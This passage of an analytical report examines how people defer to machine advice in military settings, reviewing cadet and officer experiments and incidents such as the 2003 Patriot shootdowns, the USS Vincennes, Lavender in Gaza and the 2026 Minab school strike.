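In all these experiments, people had given the robot its job. Participants may have obeyed because they thought the robot was passing on the university's request for the data or the shocks. Haring and colleagues call this delegated authority, and it is closer to endorsement than to rank. It helps explain why people might obey a toy-sized robot with a child's voice.

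### How procedure can give a machine authority

An organisation can give a machine authority without anyone intending to. The following steps are an argument about how this could happen in a headquarters, not a finding from a study of one.

A machine starts to gain authority when its recommendation becomes the default. Suppose the analyst's report form comes already filled in with the assistant's identification, "launcher". She can send that with one click, but she has to change the entry to send "tanker". She has four minutes to decide, so even a little extra work matters.

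Next, the headquarters requires a written reason for any change. The rule is meant to prevent careless overrides, which do harm when the machine is better than most analysts. But only an analyst who disagrees with the machine leaves a signed record, which investigators can find if she turns out to be wrong.

A simple model shows how this could keep her quiet. Let p be the probability, in her own judgment, that the machine is wrong. Let b be the blame she expects for going along with a wrong machine, B the blame for overriding a correct one, and c the trouble of writing the reason. Going along costs her pb on average, and overriding costs her (1 − p)B + c. Overriding is therefore better for her only if

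p > (B + c) / (B + b)

If she would be blamed equally for accepting a wrong answer and overriding a correct one, and has no form to fill in, she should override whenever she thinks the machine is probably wrong. Suppose instead that overriding a correct machine would bring three times as much blame as accepting a wrong answer, and that writing the reason is a fifth as bad for her as the smaller blame. She should then override only if she is more than 80 percent sure (3.2/4) that the machine is wrong. An analyst who is 70 percent sure that the truck is a tanker would therefore report a launcher. She still thinks the machine is wrong, so she hasn't deferred to its judgment, but the commander gets the same report as if she had. These numbers are invented. An army that punished blind acceptance more severely than mistaken overrides would create the opposite incentive.

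When an officer adopts an assistant's recommendation, the recommendation gains the backing of the officer's rank, even if the assistant appears only as a line of text on a map. Once the major has told the commander that the truck is a launcher, a lieutenant who says "tanker" contradicts the major as well as the machine. The major may also find it harder to change his mind after committing himself in front of the commander.

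Analysts' silence can then make the machine look more accurate than it is. Suppose it misidentifies 100 vehicles in 1,000. Analysts suspect 60 of these errors but object to only 20, and they never object when the machine is right. The log records overrides in 2 percent of cases. A headquarters that reads this as 98 percent accuracy will have even more reason to make the machine's answer the default.

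### What happens when juniors disagree with captains

The closest evidence on whether juniors hold back in a hierarchy when lives are at risk comes from airline crews. In a study in NASA's archive, Fischer found that captains were more likely than first officers, the second in command, to specify what the other pilot should do. Captains also expressed their intentions more forcefully. First officers sought the captain's agreement 57 percent of the time when they talked about their own planned actions, while captains almost never asked permission.

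Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew for *Silence That May Kill*. The crew said they had stayed silent in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers (the senior cabin crew). The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure.

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents*, examined transcripts of 172 cockpit recordings from accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone raised a safety concern in all but two, so these accidents rarely happened because nobody spoke up. Listeners took up some of the concerns and ignored or dismissed others.

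The two findings are compatible. A crew can have many chances to speak up in one accident, miss most of them, and still count as having raised a concern because one person did so once. People may also speak more readily when the danger is obvious. Accident recordings leave out the flights on which a warning prevented a crash, so they can't show how often speaking up works. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, studied how flight crews responded to warnings in 45 transcripts. They conclude that engaging with a concern helps the crew form a shared, accurate picture of the risk, which may avert an accident.

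Applying this to military AI is an inference. Both settings have a hierarchy, little time and severe consequences, and an analyst may have the same reasons to keep quiet as a first officer. She may even find it harder to speak up, because a first officer can point to an instrument that the captain can also read, while she can't see why the assistant called the truck a launcher and so has more trouble saying where it went wrong. But a headquarters has more people than a cockpit, and one of them may agree with her.

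The research on listening suggests that a machine also gives a major another way to dismiss a lieutenant's doubt. Normally he has to give a reason or rely on his rank. With a machine, he can say that the system is 90 percent accurate, which sounds like an answer but doesn't address what she saw, because the figure is an average over many vehicles and her objection is about one in particular.

### Could a machine object when a junior won't?

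A machine might also make dissent easier. It has no career to protect and no friendship with the major to damage, so the fears that Bienefeld and Grote's crew members described don't apply to it. A headquarters could set up the assistant to list the evidence against every identification, including those senior officers have already accepted. If the major reports a launcher, the commander's screen might show that the wheel spacing also fits a common fuel tanker.

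Saunderson and Nejat's results give some reason to think officers would listen to a machine, since their robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority. Gall and Stanton's results weakly support the same conclusion. But neither experiment had a machine challenge a decision that a senior officer had already announced.

A machine's objection could also make it easier for a junior officer to speak up, because "The system has flagged the wheel spacing" is easier for a lieutenant to say to a major than "I think you're wrong." The endorsement that makes it hard for her to contradict the machine would help her when it agrees with her. It is less certain that hearing someone else object makes people braver. Haslam and colleagues found that group pressure to disobey affected how far Milgram's participants went. But FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* summarises a later replication in which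 people who watched someone refuse to continue obeyed as often as people who had not.

The cockpit recordings are the strongest reason for doubt. If captains can ignore a colleague sitting beside them, a commander can close a warning box. He won't have to face a hurt or angry lieutenant afterwards. If the assistant objects to everything, he will soon stop reading its objections. The command also controls how the assistant works, so a commander who dislikes its warnings may be able to have them turned off.

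A machine also can't raise what only the analyst knows, such as her earlier sightings of the truck. If she comes to think of objecting as the assistant's job, she may assume from its silence that there is nothing to object to, and not mention what she knows.

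## How do soldiers and cadets respond to machine advice?

In the few experiments with military participants, people followed machine advice about as readily as human advice, or less readily. American cadets followed an AI's wrong identifications of aircraft less than half as often as civilians did. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from a machine than when it came from an intelligence officer. But about half of a small group of cadets changed their answer to a moral dilemma after a recommendation, whether it came from a robot or a person.

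Nobody in these experiments was under fire, and only the dilemma involved a machine with a face. The results are therefore better evidence of whether military people follow machines than of whether humanlike cues make them do so.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared future officers with civilians on the same task in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets came from every field of study because they were recruited through a compulsory international relations course. A little under half of those invited completed the survey, for which they received very little course credit. The comparison group was 702 civilians in nine countries who had taken the survey in 2022, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

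Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft was obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

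In most rounds a teammate then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, participants read that their team couldn't reach them, and they got no advice.

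Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Civilians changed about as many answers for the half-tested adviser as for the well-tested one. Cadets responded almost the same way to an AI adviser (6.5 percent of answers changed) as to a human one (6.1 percent).

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Relying more on tested equipment is sensible, but in this experiment the description of the adviser was unrelated to its accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. The cadets were responding to an assurance about the adviser that they had no way to check. If a command tells its analysts that a system has passed extensive tests, and the tests didn't cover farm vehicles in low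 sun, analysts who respond as these cadets did may rely on the system more than they should.

### What the percentages count

The results include several rates that look alike but have different denominators.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, in the paper's tables | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
| Answer changed, in the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not defined |
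| Wrong advice followed | 3.9% | 9.0% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Wrong advice followed, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Right advice "rejected" | 44.4% | 45.1% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The rates of 14 and 23 percent include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change their answer. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was randomly right half the time, the adviser should have contradicted participants in about half of the rounds. The switch rate, which counts only those rounds, was therefore at most about 28 percent for cadets and 46 percent for civilians. Even the higher figure is well below the two-thirds rate in the civilian drone task.

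It is unclear what the lower rates of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians measure. Including the rounds without advice would reduce the civilians' 23 percent only to about 20, and counting only disagreements with the adviser would raise it. Perhaps the lower rates include only some of the changes, such as those towards the adviser's answer. On either measure, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 percent as often as civilians, so this uncertainty hardly affects the comparison between the groups.

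For wrong advice, the adjusted estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent are more useful because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice. The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are about half as high because about half the rounds they cover had right advice. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds for all these figures, since participants couldn't always verify the answer by looking in the harder rounds.

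The figures for rejected right advice probably count as rejections some cases in which people's first answer was already right and they kept it. Civilians are reported to have rejected right advice 718 times in 1,592 rounds. That total is about the number of all the easier rounds in which civilians had AI advice, and only about half of those, some 800, can have had right advice. If all 718 were real rejections, civilians would have refused about nine out of ten pieces of right advice, which is unlikely.

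Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The counts can't support either conclusion if they include people who agreed with the AI. Cadets were probably right more often to begin with, so more of their unchanged answers would have been correct. They may have been better than civilians at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice.

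### Did West Point teach cadets to resist wrong advice?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets could tell the aircraft apart. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

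A simple model shows how much a difference in accuracy could matter. Suppose cadets and civilians have the same attitude to machines. Both keep an answer when they know it is right, and both give way equally often when they are guessing and the AI contradicts them. On a two-choice task, half of all guesses are right on average, so someone who scores 77 percent knows the answer in 54 percent of rounds and guesses in the other 46 percent. Someone who scores 52 percent knows the answer in only 4 percent of rounds and guesses in 96 percent.

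Wrong advice contradicts a guesser only when the guess is right, which is half the time. Cadets would therefore be open to wrong advice in 23 percent of rounds and civilians in 48 percent, so cadets would follow it 48 percent as often as civilians. In the adjusted estimates, they followed it 46 percent as often (8.3 against 18.2). A difference in skill could explain nearly all of the gap, even if West Point had taught the cadets nothing about AI.

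The model is rough, since accuracy in the test may have differed from accuracy in practice, where the images were clear and there was no time limit. The model also predicts that people will follow right and wrong advice equally often. But if half of the rounds had right advice, civilians followed it in only about 10 percent of those rounds, compared with 18 percent of the rounds with wrong advice. Some civilians may therefore have given up answers they had good reason to believe, as the theory of automation bias predicts.

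Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. But those scores came from five two-choice questions, which are a poor test of skill. Luck alone would produce about four fifths of the variation in the civilians' scores, so the adjustment removes only a little of the real difference in ability.

In the researchers' model, neither a person's background in AI nor their trust in AI made a detectable difference to how much wrong advice they followed. If education about AI had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have followed less wrong advice. The analysis covered only 870 rounds and could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support that explanation.

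Another problem is that the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology and most people still know little about AI. Yet they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to those three years. Students at an ordinary American university in 2025 would have made a better comparison group. They would also have been closer to the cadets in nationality and perhaps in motivation, since the civilians, who scored 52 percent on clear pictures, may not have been trying very hard.

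Military training also teaches people to rely on some machines, as well as to question them. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The West Point survey can't show whether such habits make officers rely too much on less dependable systems.

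The survey also left out much of what makes a real decision hard. Participants had only seconds to look, but no lives depended on their answers and no superior was waiting. The adviser gave only a sentence or two and couldn't argue back the way the analyst's chat assistant can. Because everyone gave a first answer before seeing any advice, the survey couldn't measure errors of omission.

### Does a little knowledge of AI make people follow it more?

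The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, split evenly across nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They wanted to know whether people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most. They expected people with no knowledge to be wary, people with some knowledge to overestimate their understanding, and people with a lot to know AI's limits. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident.

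The researchers combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a score from 0 to 1. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20 percent at the lowest score to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest score. As in the tables for the West Point study, these percentages cover all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person.

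The fall at the top is less secure than the rise. In the regression, the part of the log-odds of changing an answer that depends on a person's score B is

1.289B − 1.547B²

This expression is highest at B = 0.42. The probability falls to 16 percent only at a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, it is about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people who know nothing about AI. That estimate depends on very few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

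Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn say that the people in the middle of the curve relied on the AI too much, but the curve shows only that they relied on it more. To support their claim, Horowitz and Kahn would need to show that those people accepted more wrong advice without accepting more right advice.

Kahn and colleagues think the West Point cadets had moved along this curve towards good calibration. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the score. In the simple averages of the nine-country data, people switched most at a score of about 0.2, which would put the cadets well past the peak. In the regression, the peak is almost exactly at the cadets' score, so they should have switched more than the civilians, who averaged 0.25. They switched less, so something other than their knowledge of AI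 probably mattered more.

The nine-country study also found that members of the public changed their answers most often for a well-tested human adviser, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think an unfinished algorithm is better than an inexperienced analyst, who could easily make mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Their later results count against that, because cadets were much better at it and changed fewer answers. These results are also a reason for caution about other attempts to predict soldiers' behavior from civilians'.

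### Three months with a robot adviser

The longest experiment on humanlike advisers tested cadets at the US Air Force Academy. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 41 cadets to work with a robot and 21 to work with a human for three months in a course on military strategy. The robot had a realistic face with blue eyes, mounted on a white base. Both kinds of adviser helped cadets in a simulated command post with tasks such as gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

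At the end, the cadets faced a war dilemma with five options. They could sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, do the reverse, or choose one of three compromises. After choosing, they read a recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing civilians. They chose again, read a recommendation from the same adviser to minimise civilian deaths instead, and chose a last time.

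After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot (49 percent) and 10 of the 21 advised by the human (48 percent) changed their choice. When the adviser reversed the recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, including all 10 advised by the human.

Tossell and colleagues' sample is too small to show that a robot has as much moral influence as a person, though they come close to saying so. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 26 percentage points either way, so the robot could have been much less or much more influential than the human.

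No group of cadets answered the dilemma three times without advice, so some may have changed their answer just because they were asked again, especially if they took the repeated question as a hint that they had chosen badly. This can't be the whole explanation, because everyone who changed after the last recommendation moved towards fewer civilian deaths, as it had proposed, and people who were merely unsure would have moved in both directions. The recommendations probably had an effect, but a line of text that named no adviser might have had the same effect.

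The cadets' explanations suggest that many were responding to the argument. About half mentioned minimising deaths after being advised to do so, and 18 percent mentioned trust in the adviser. Statements that amounted to following orders never exceeded 8 percent. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another said of the human adviser, "He's an idiot". However, the cadets gave these explanations after making their choices, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

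Tossell and colleagues also report a lasting effect on nearly half of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first recommendation. Sixteen ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one. But in the whole group, only one cadet finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, while 19 finished less willing. So at least 13 of the 14 must have finished less willing than they started, which is the direction of the most recent advice. This suggests that the latest recommendation had the most influence, rather than that the first one had a lasting effect.

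The experiment shows little about the effects of faces and voices, even though the robot had both. Cadets read the recommendations as text whichever adviser they had, so any effect of the robot's appearance had to come from their memory of working with it. No group had met the robot only briefly, so we can't say what the three months contributed. That much time doesn't guarantee a strong bond, since one cadet couldn't remember who the human adviser was.

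A moral dilemma also differs from identifying a truck because a cadet can't resolve it by measuring a physical feature such as wheel spacing. If she reads that another option would result in fewer deaths, she can check the arithmetic and then decide whether the number of deaths should determine her choice. If she changes her mind after thinking about it, she hasn't deferred, but the experiment can't distinguish her from someone who assumed the adviser knew better.

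### Would soldiers approve a strike on a machine's recommendation?

The largest experimental study of military personnel found that they trusted a machine less than a colleague. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments recreated the interface and functions of a real system that supports targeting decisions.

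Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes less readily if an AI system had supplied the information than if an intelligence officer had. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is one study with clear limitations.

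These results matter because much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes that officers will approve whatever the machine recommends. Shereshevsky points out that scholars have repeated this assumption without testing it, and that other research finds people reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. His participants also resembled the people who make such decisions much more closely than students or online volunteers do.

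Officers who prefer human sources could still approve too many strikes recommended by a machine. Suppose they approve 90 percent of the strikes a colleague recommends and 80 percent of those a machine recommends. They trust the machine less but still accept most of its recommendations. To find out whether they rely on it too much, researchers would have to include clearly wrong recommendations and count how many the officers approved.

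Similarly, lower approval of machine advice isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. An officer could be right to hesitate over a strike that may kill many civilians. She might be right to hesitate just as long if a colleague recommended the strike, in which case her mistake would be trusting the colleague too much.

Extra detail can also help or mislead an officer. If she can see the source of a target's identification, she can judge whether the source is reliable, and her approval then depends less on whether a person or a machine supplied the identification. But extra detail may just make a recommendation look more convincing. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A stronger test would give officers detailed explanations for both good and bad recommendations and measure whether they became better at telling the two apart.

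The stakes may help explain why the Israeli participants preferred human advice and the West Point cadets did not. The cadets were naming aircraft from pictures, while the Israelis were deciding whether to authorise a strike that could kill bystanders. The groups also differed in country and experience, so the results can't be attributed to any single difference. If people become more reluctant to follow a machine when more lives are at risk, experiments on identification may overestimate how readily they would approve a strike on a machine's advice. Real decisions are often divided, though, and an analyst who identifies a target may doubt the machine less because someone else decides whether to strike.

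### What officers say about trusting AI

Researchers have surveyed officers several times about what would lead them to trust a military AI system. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked whether senior officers would trust AI to inform strategic decisions. He ran a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this kind of survey, people judge descriptions of a product or policy whose features vary at random, so the researcher can measure how much each feature matters.

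In a related survey experiment, described in his article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko varied nine attributes of military AI, including how commanders would use it, for what outcomes and with what oversight. Service members generally questioned the merits of working with such machines in a hypothetical war against a powerful rival. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it would be and how it was regulated. Like the West Point cadets, they seem to have paid attention to what they were told about a system's quality and supervision.

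Cadets also hold more cautious views of AI than civilians. In the West Point survey, Kahn and colleagues subtracted the share of people who disagreed with each statement from the share who agreed. The result for "AI is generally more accurate than humans" was −7 points among cadets and +27 among civilians. Cadets were also more likely to think AI dangerous (+36 against +16). Yet they were more enthusiastic than civilians about its possible benefits, so their caution doesn't come from a general dislike of the technology. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, had already examined the assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, that research shows that military people can trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use.

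These surveys measure trust, but people can rely on a machine they don't trust. Lushenko (2023) warns in the title of an article that officers "can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies that they don't trust". An officer might do this because the command has already adopted the system, or because she expects the enemy to have one. Officers at a headquarters could then routinely act on a machine's advice despite distrusting it. Commanders would be falsely reassured if they took officers' stated distrust of AI as evidence that those officers would catch its mistakes.

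### Would medics hand decisions to an AI that thinks like them?

British and American researchers have begun to test delegation, which goes further than taking advice. In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton, using methods from In the Moment, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design but reports no results.

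The trials concerned triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. The researchers chose problems with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before the victim, or a soldier from a similar background before someone else with comparable injuries. They measured each participant's priorities, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to him or her. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

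Because participants didn't know this, the trials can test whether people prefer to delegate to someone who shares their priorities, but not whether a medic would hand the same decisions to something she knew to be a machine. Several of the Air Force cadets doubted that a computer could understand morality at all, which gives some reason to expect a difference. The comparison isn't exact, because those cadets could reject the advice, while a medic who delegates gives up the decision.

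An AI that shares a medic's priorities could help her when there are too many casualties for one person to assess. She could roughly predict its decisions and concentrate on treating patients. But it might share her priorities and still make medical errors, such as missing internal bleeding. If she delegates because its choices feel familiar, she may not realize that she still doesn't know how accurately it judges injuries.

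## What part has deference to AI played in real military operations?

Soldiers and analysts have acted on wrong machine output in several operations, and deference probably contributed to some of these errors. Nobody has shown how much it contributed, because haste, bad data or commanders' orders could explain much of what happened in each case. Most of the machines had no humanlike cues. The clearest exception is a chatbot that an American analyst used to produce a false intelligence report in 2026.

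### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming for them and fired.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the board of inquiry whose findings the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004. The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and listed several other causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment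 was still in transit, so the crew couldn't easily consult anyone with a fuller picture of the sky. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been ordered only to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. If this account is right, any deference came earlier, when people decided to leave the system in automatic mode, since nobody accepted a bad recommendation in the final seconds.

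In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the Patriot's performance. Its task force found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach made sense for a war with heavy missile attacks. But the task force counted only nine ballistic-missile attacks in the 2003 war and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack.

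If each flight passed one battery and the computer mistook only one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise more than four false alarms for every real attack. A crew that believed every alarm would then usually be wrong. The real error rate may have been different, but the example shows why a level of trust that is appropriate in one war can be excessive in another.

The Patriot incidents are the best-documented case of soldiers relying too much on a military machine. Soldiers can evidently do this even when the machine does not seem at all human, since the Patriot system showed its crews symbols and warnings and had no face, persona or ability to converse.

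### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error on 3 July 1988. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard, after telling their captain that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found from the ship's data tapes that the airliner was also sending a civilian identification code. A crew member had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airport the airliner had left. Once the crew expected a fighter, some of them seem to have misread later data as confirmation. In his report, Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment". One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial,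 but the captain had less than four minutes to decide while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display. Distrust of the machine is therefore too simple an explanation for the crew's actions. In a 1992 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway also examined the possibility that operators had looked up an outdated track number. The system had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

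Algorithm aversion therefore doesn't fit the case well, since nobody seems to have considered the machine's reading and rejected it. Humanlike cues played no part either. Still, 290 people might have survived if the crew had relied more on Aegis. Patriot crews might have saved three people by relying less on their system.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

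One officer said that personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp". They might spend about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the report's claim that the system was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. Abraham's sources said the army had learned this by checking a sample and still approved broad use of the list.

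The army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the software was a database for comparing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal conditions for an attack. Outsiders haven't been able to check either account against the army's records. Both could be partly true if the written rules required an examination that officers often didn't carry out.

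A later view is that the errors came mainly from the thresholds commanders set. A system can score people, but someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. In an invented example, 5,000 people score above a strict threshold, and 4 percent of them, or 200, are not militants. If a commander who wants more targets lowers the threshold, and this adds another 5,000 people of whom 16 percent are not militants, the list now has 1,000 mistakes, or 10 percent. The number of wrongly listed people has risen fivefold, even though the officers' trust in the machine hasn't changed. Abraham's sources said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold.

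They also said that commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If that is true, many civilians would have died even with no errors in the list.

An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds under such a policy may be obeying her commanders rather than deferring to the machine. She could think that one name in ten is wrong and know that her superiors have accepted this error rate. This would also reconcile the testimony with Shereshevsky's experiment, in which Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from an AI. People who prefer a human source when the choice is theirs may still approve a machine's list when the army expects them to.

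Some of the testimony suggests deference. One officer expressed more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added that the machine "did it coldly". The officer seems to have valued the machine for lacking human feelings, the opposite of what Johnson's hypothesis predicts. The report describes no voice, persona or conversation.

### The school in Minab

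On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its account of the Pentagon's investigation comes from unnamed officials who took part. The Pentagon has not published the report, although lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

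The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven, the targeting software, along with other potential targets, and it eventually became a recommended target for the first day.

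That doesn't establish that Maven chose the school, because the software may only have given high priority to a site that people had already put on a target list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack it. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but the role of AI remained unresolved (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

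The best evidence of over-reliance comes from the officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They didn't know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. If an officer skipped a check because Maven had raised no warning, that was an error of omission. But the published accounts don't identify anyone who did this, and some of the people who expected warnings may have checked the site anyway.

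Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Former officers and others familiar with the campaign told him that the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Human reviewers should have checked the compound again in the day or two before the strike. Software could have compared old and new satellite images, but reviewers normally request this only after noticing something odd. On this account, more use of AI might have saved the school. His sources were mostly anonymous, and they spoke six months before the officials described the investigation.

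These explanations are compatible. People let the database go out of date, and others may then have assumed the software would catch the problem. An analyst who distrusted Maven and checked the database herself would have found the same wrong label. She would have needed recent images or an internet search to learn that the site was a school.

Haste made that less likely. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had prepared many targets in advance and people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long they spent on each target. But if comparing old and new images took an hour per site, 1,000 sites would have taken 125 analysts a full eight-hour day. The officials said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

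Staff cuts also removed people who might have noticed the problem. The Pentagon had cut several of its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, and the officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's original Maven project, also blames a long decline in targeting as a career. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

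Maven included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, but reports differ on what it did. Albergotti describes it as a tool that scans and summarises documents. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

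A fluent legal justification might make a poorly checked target look well checked, but nobody has reported that one existed for the school or that an officer discussed the site with a chatbot. The case therefore offers no evidence about humanlike cues.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

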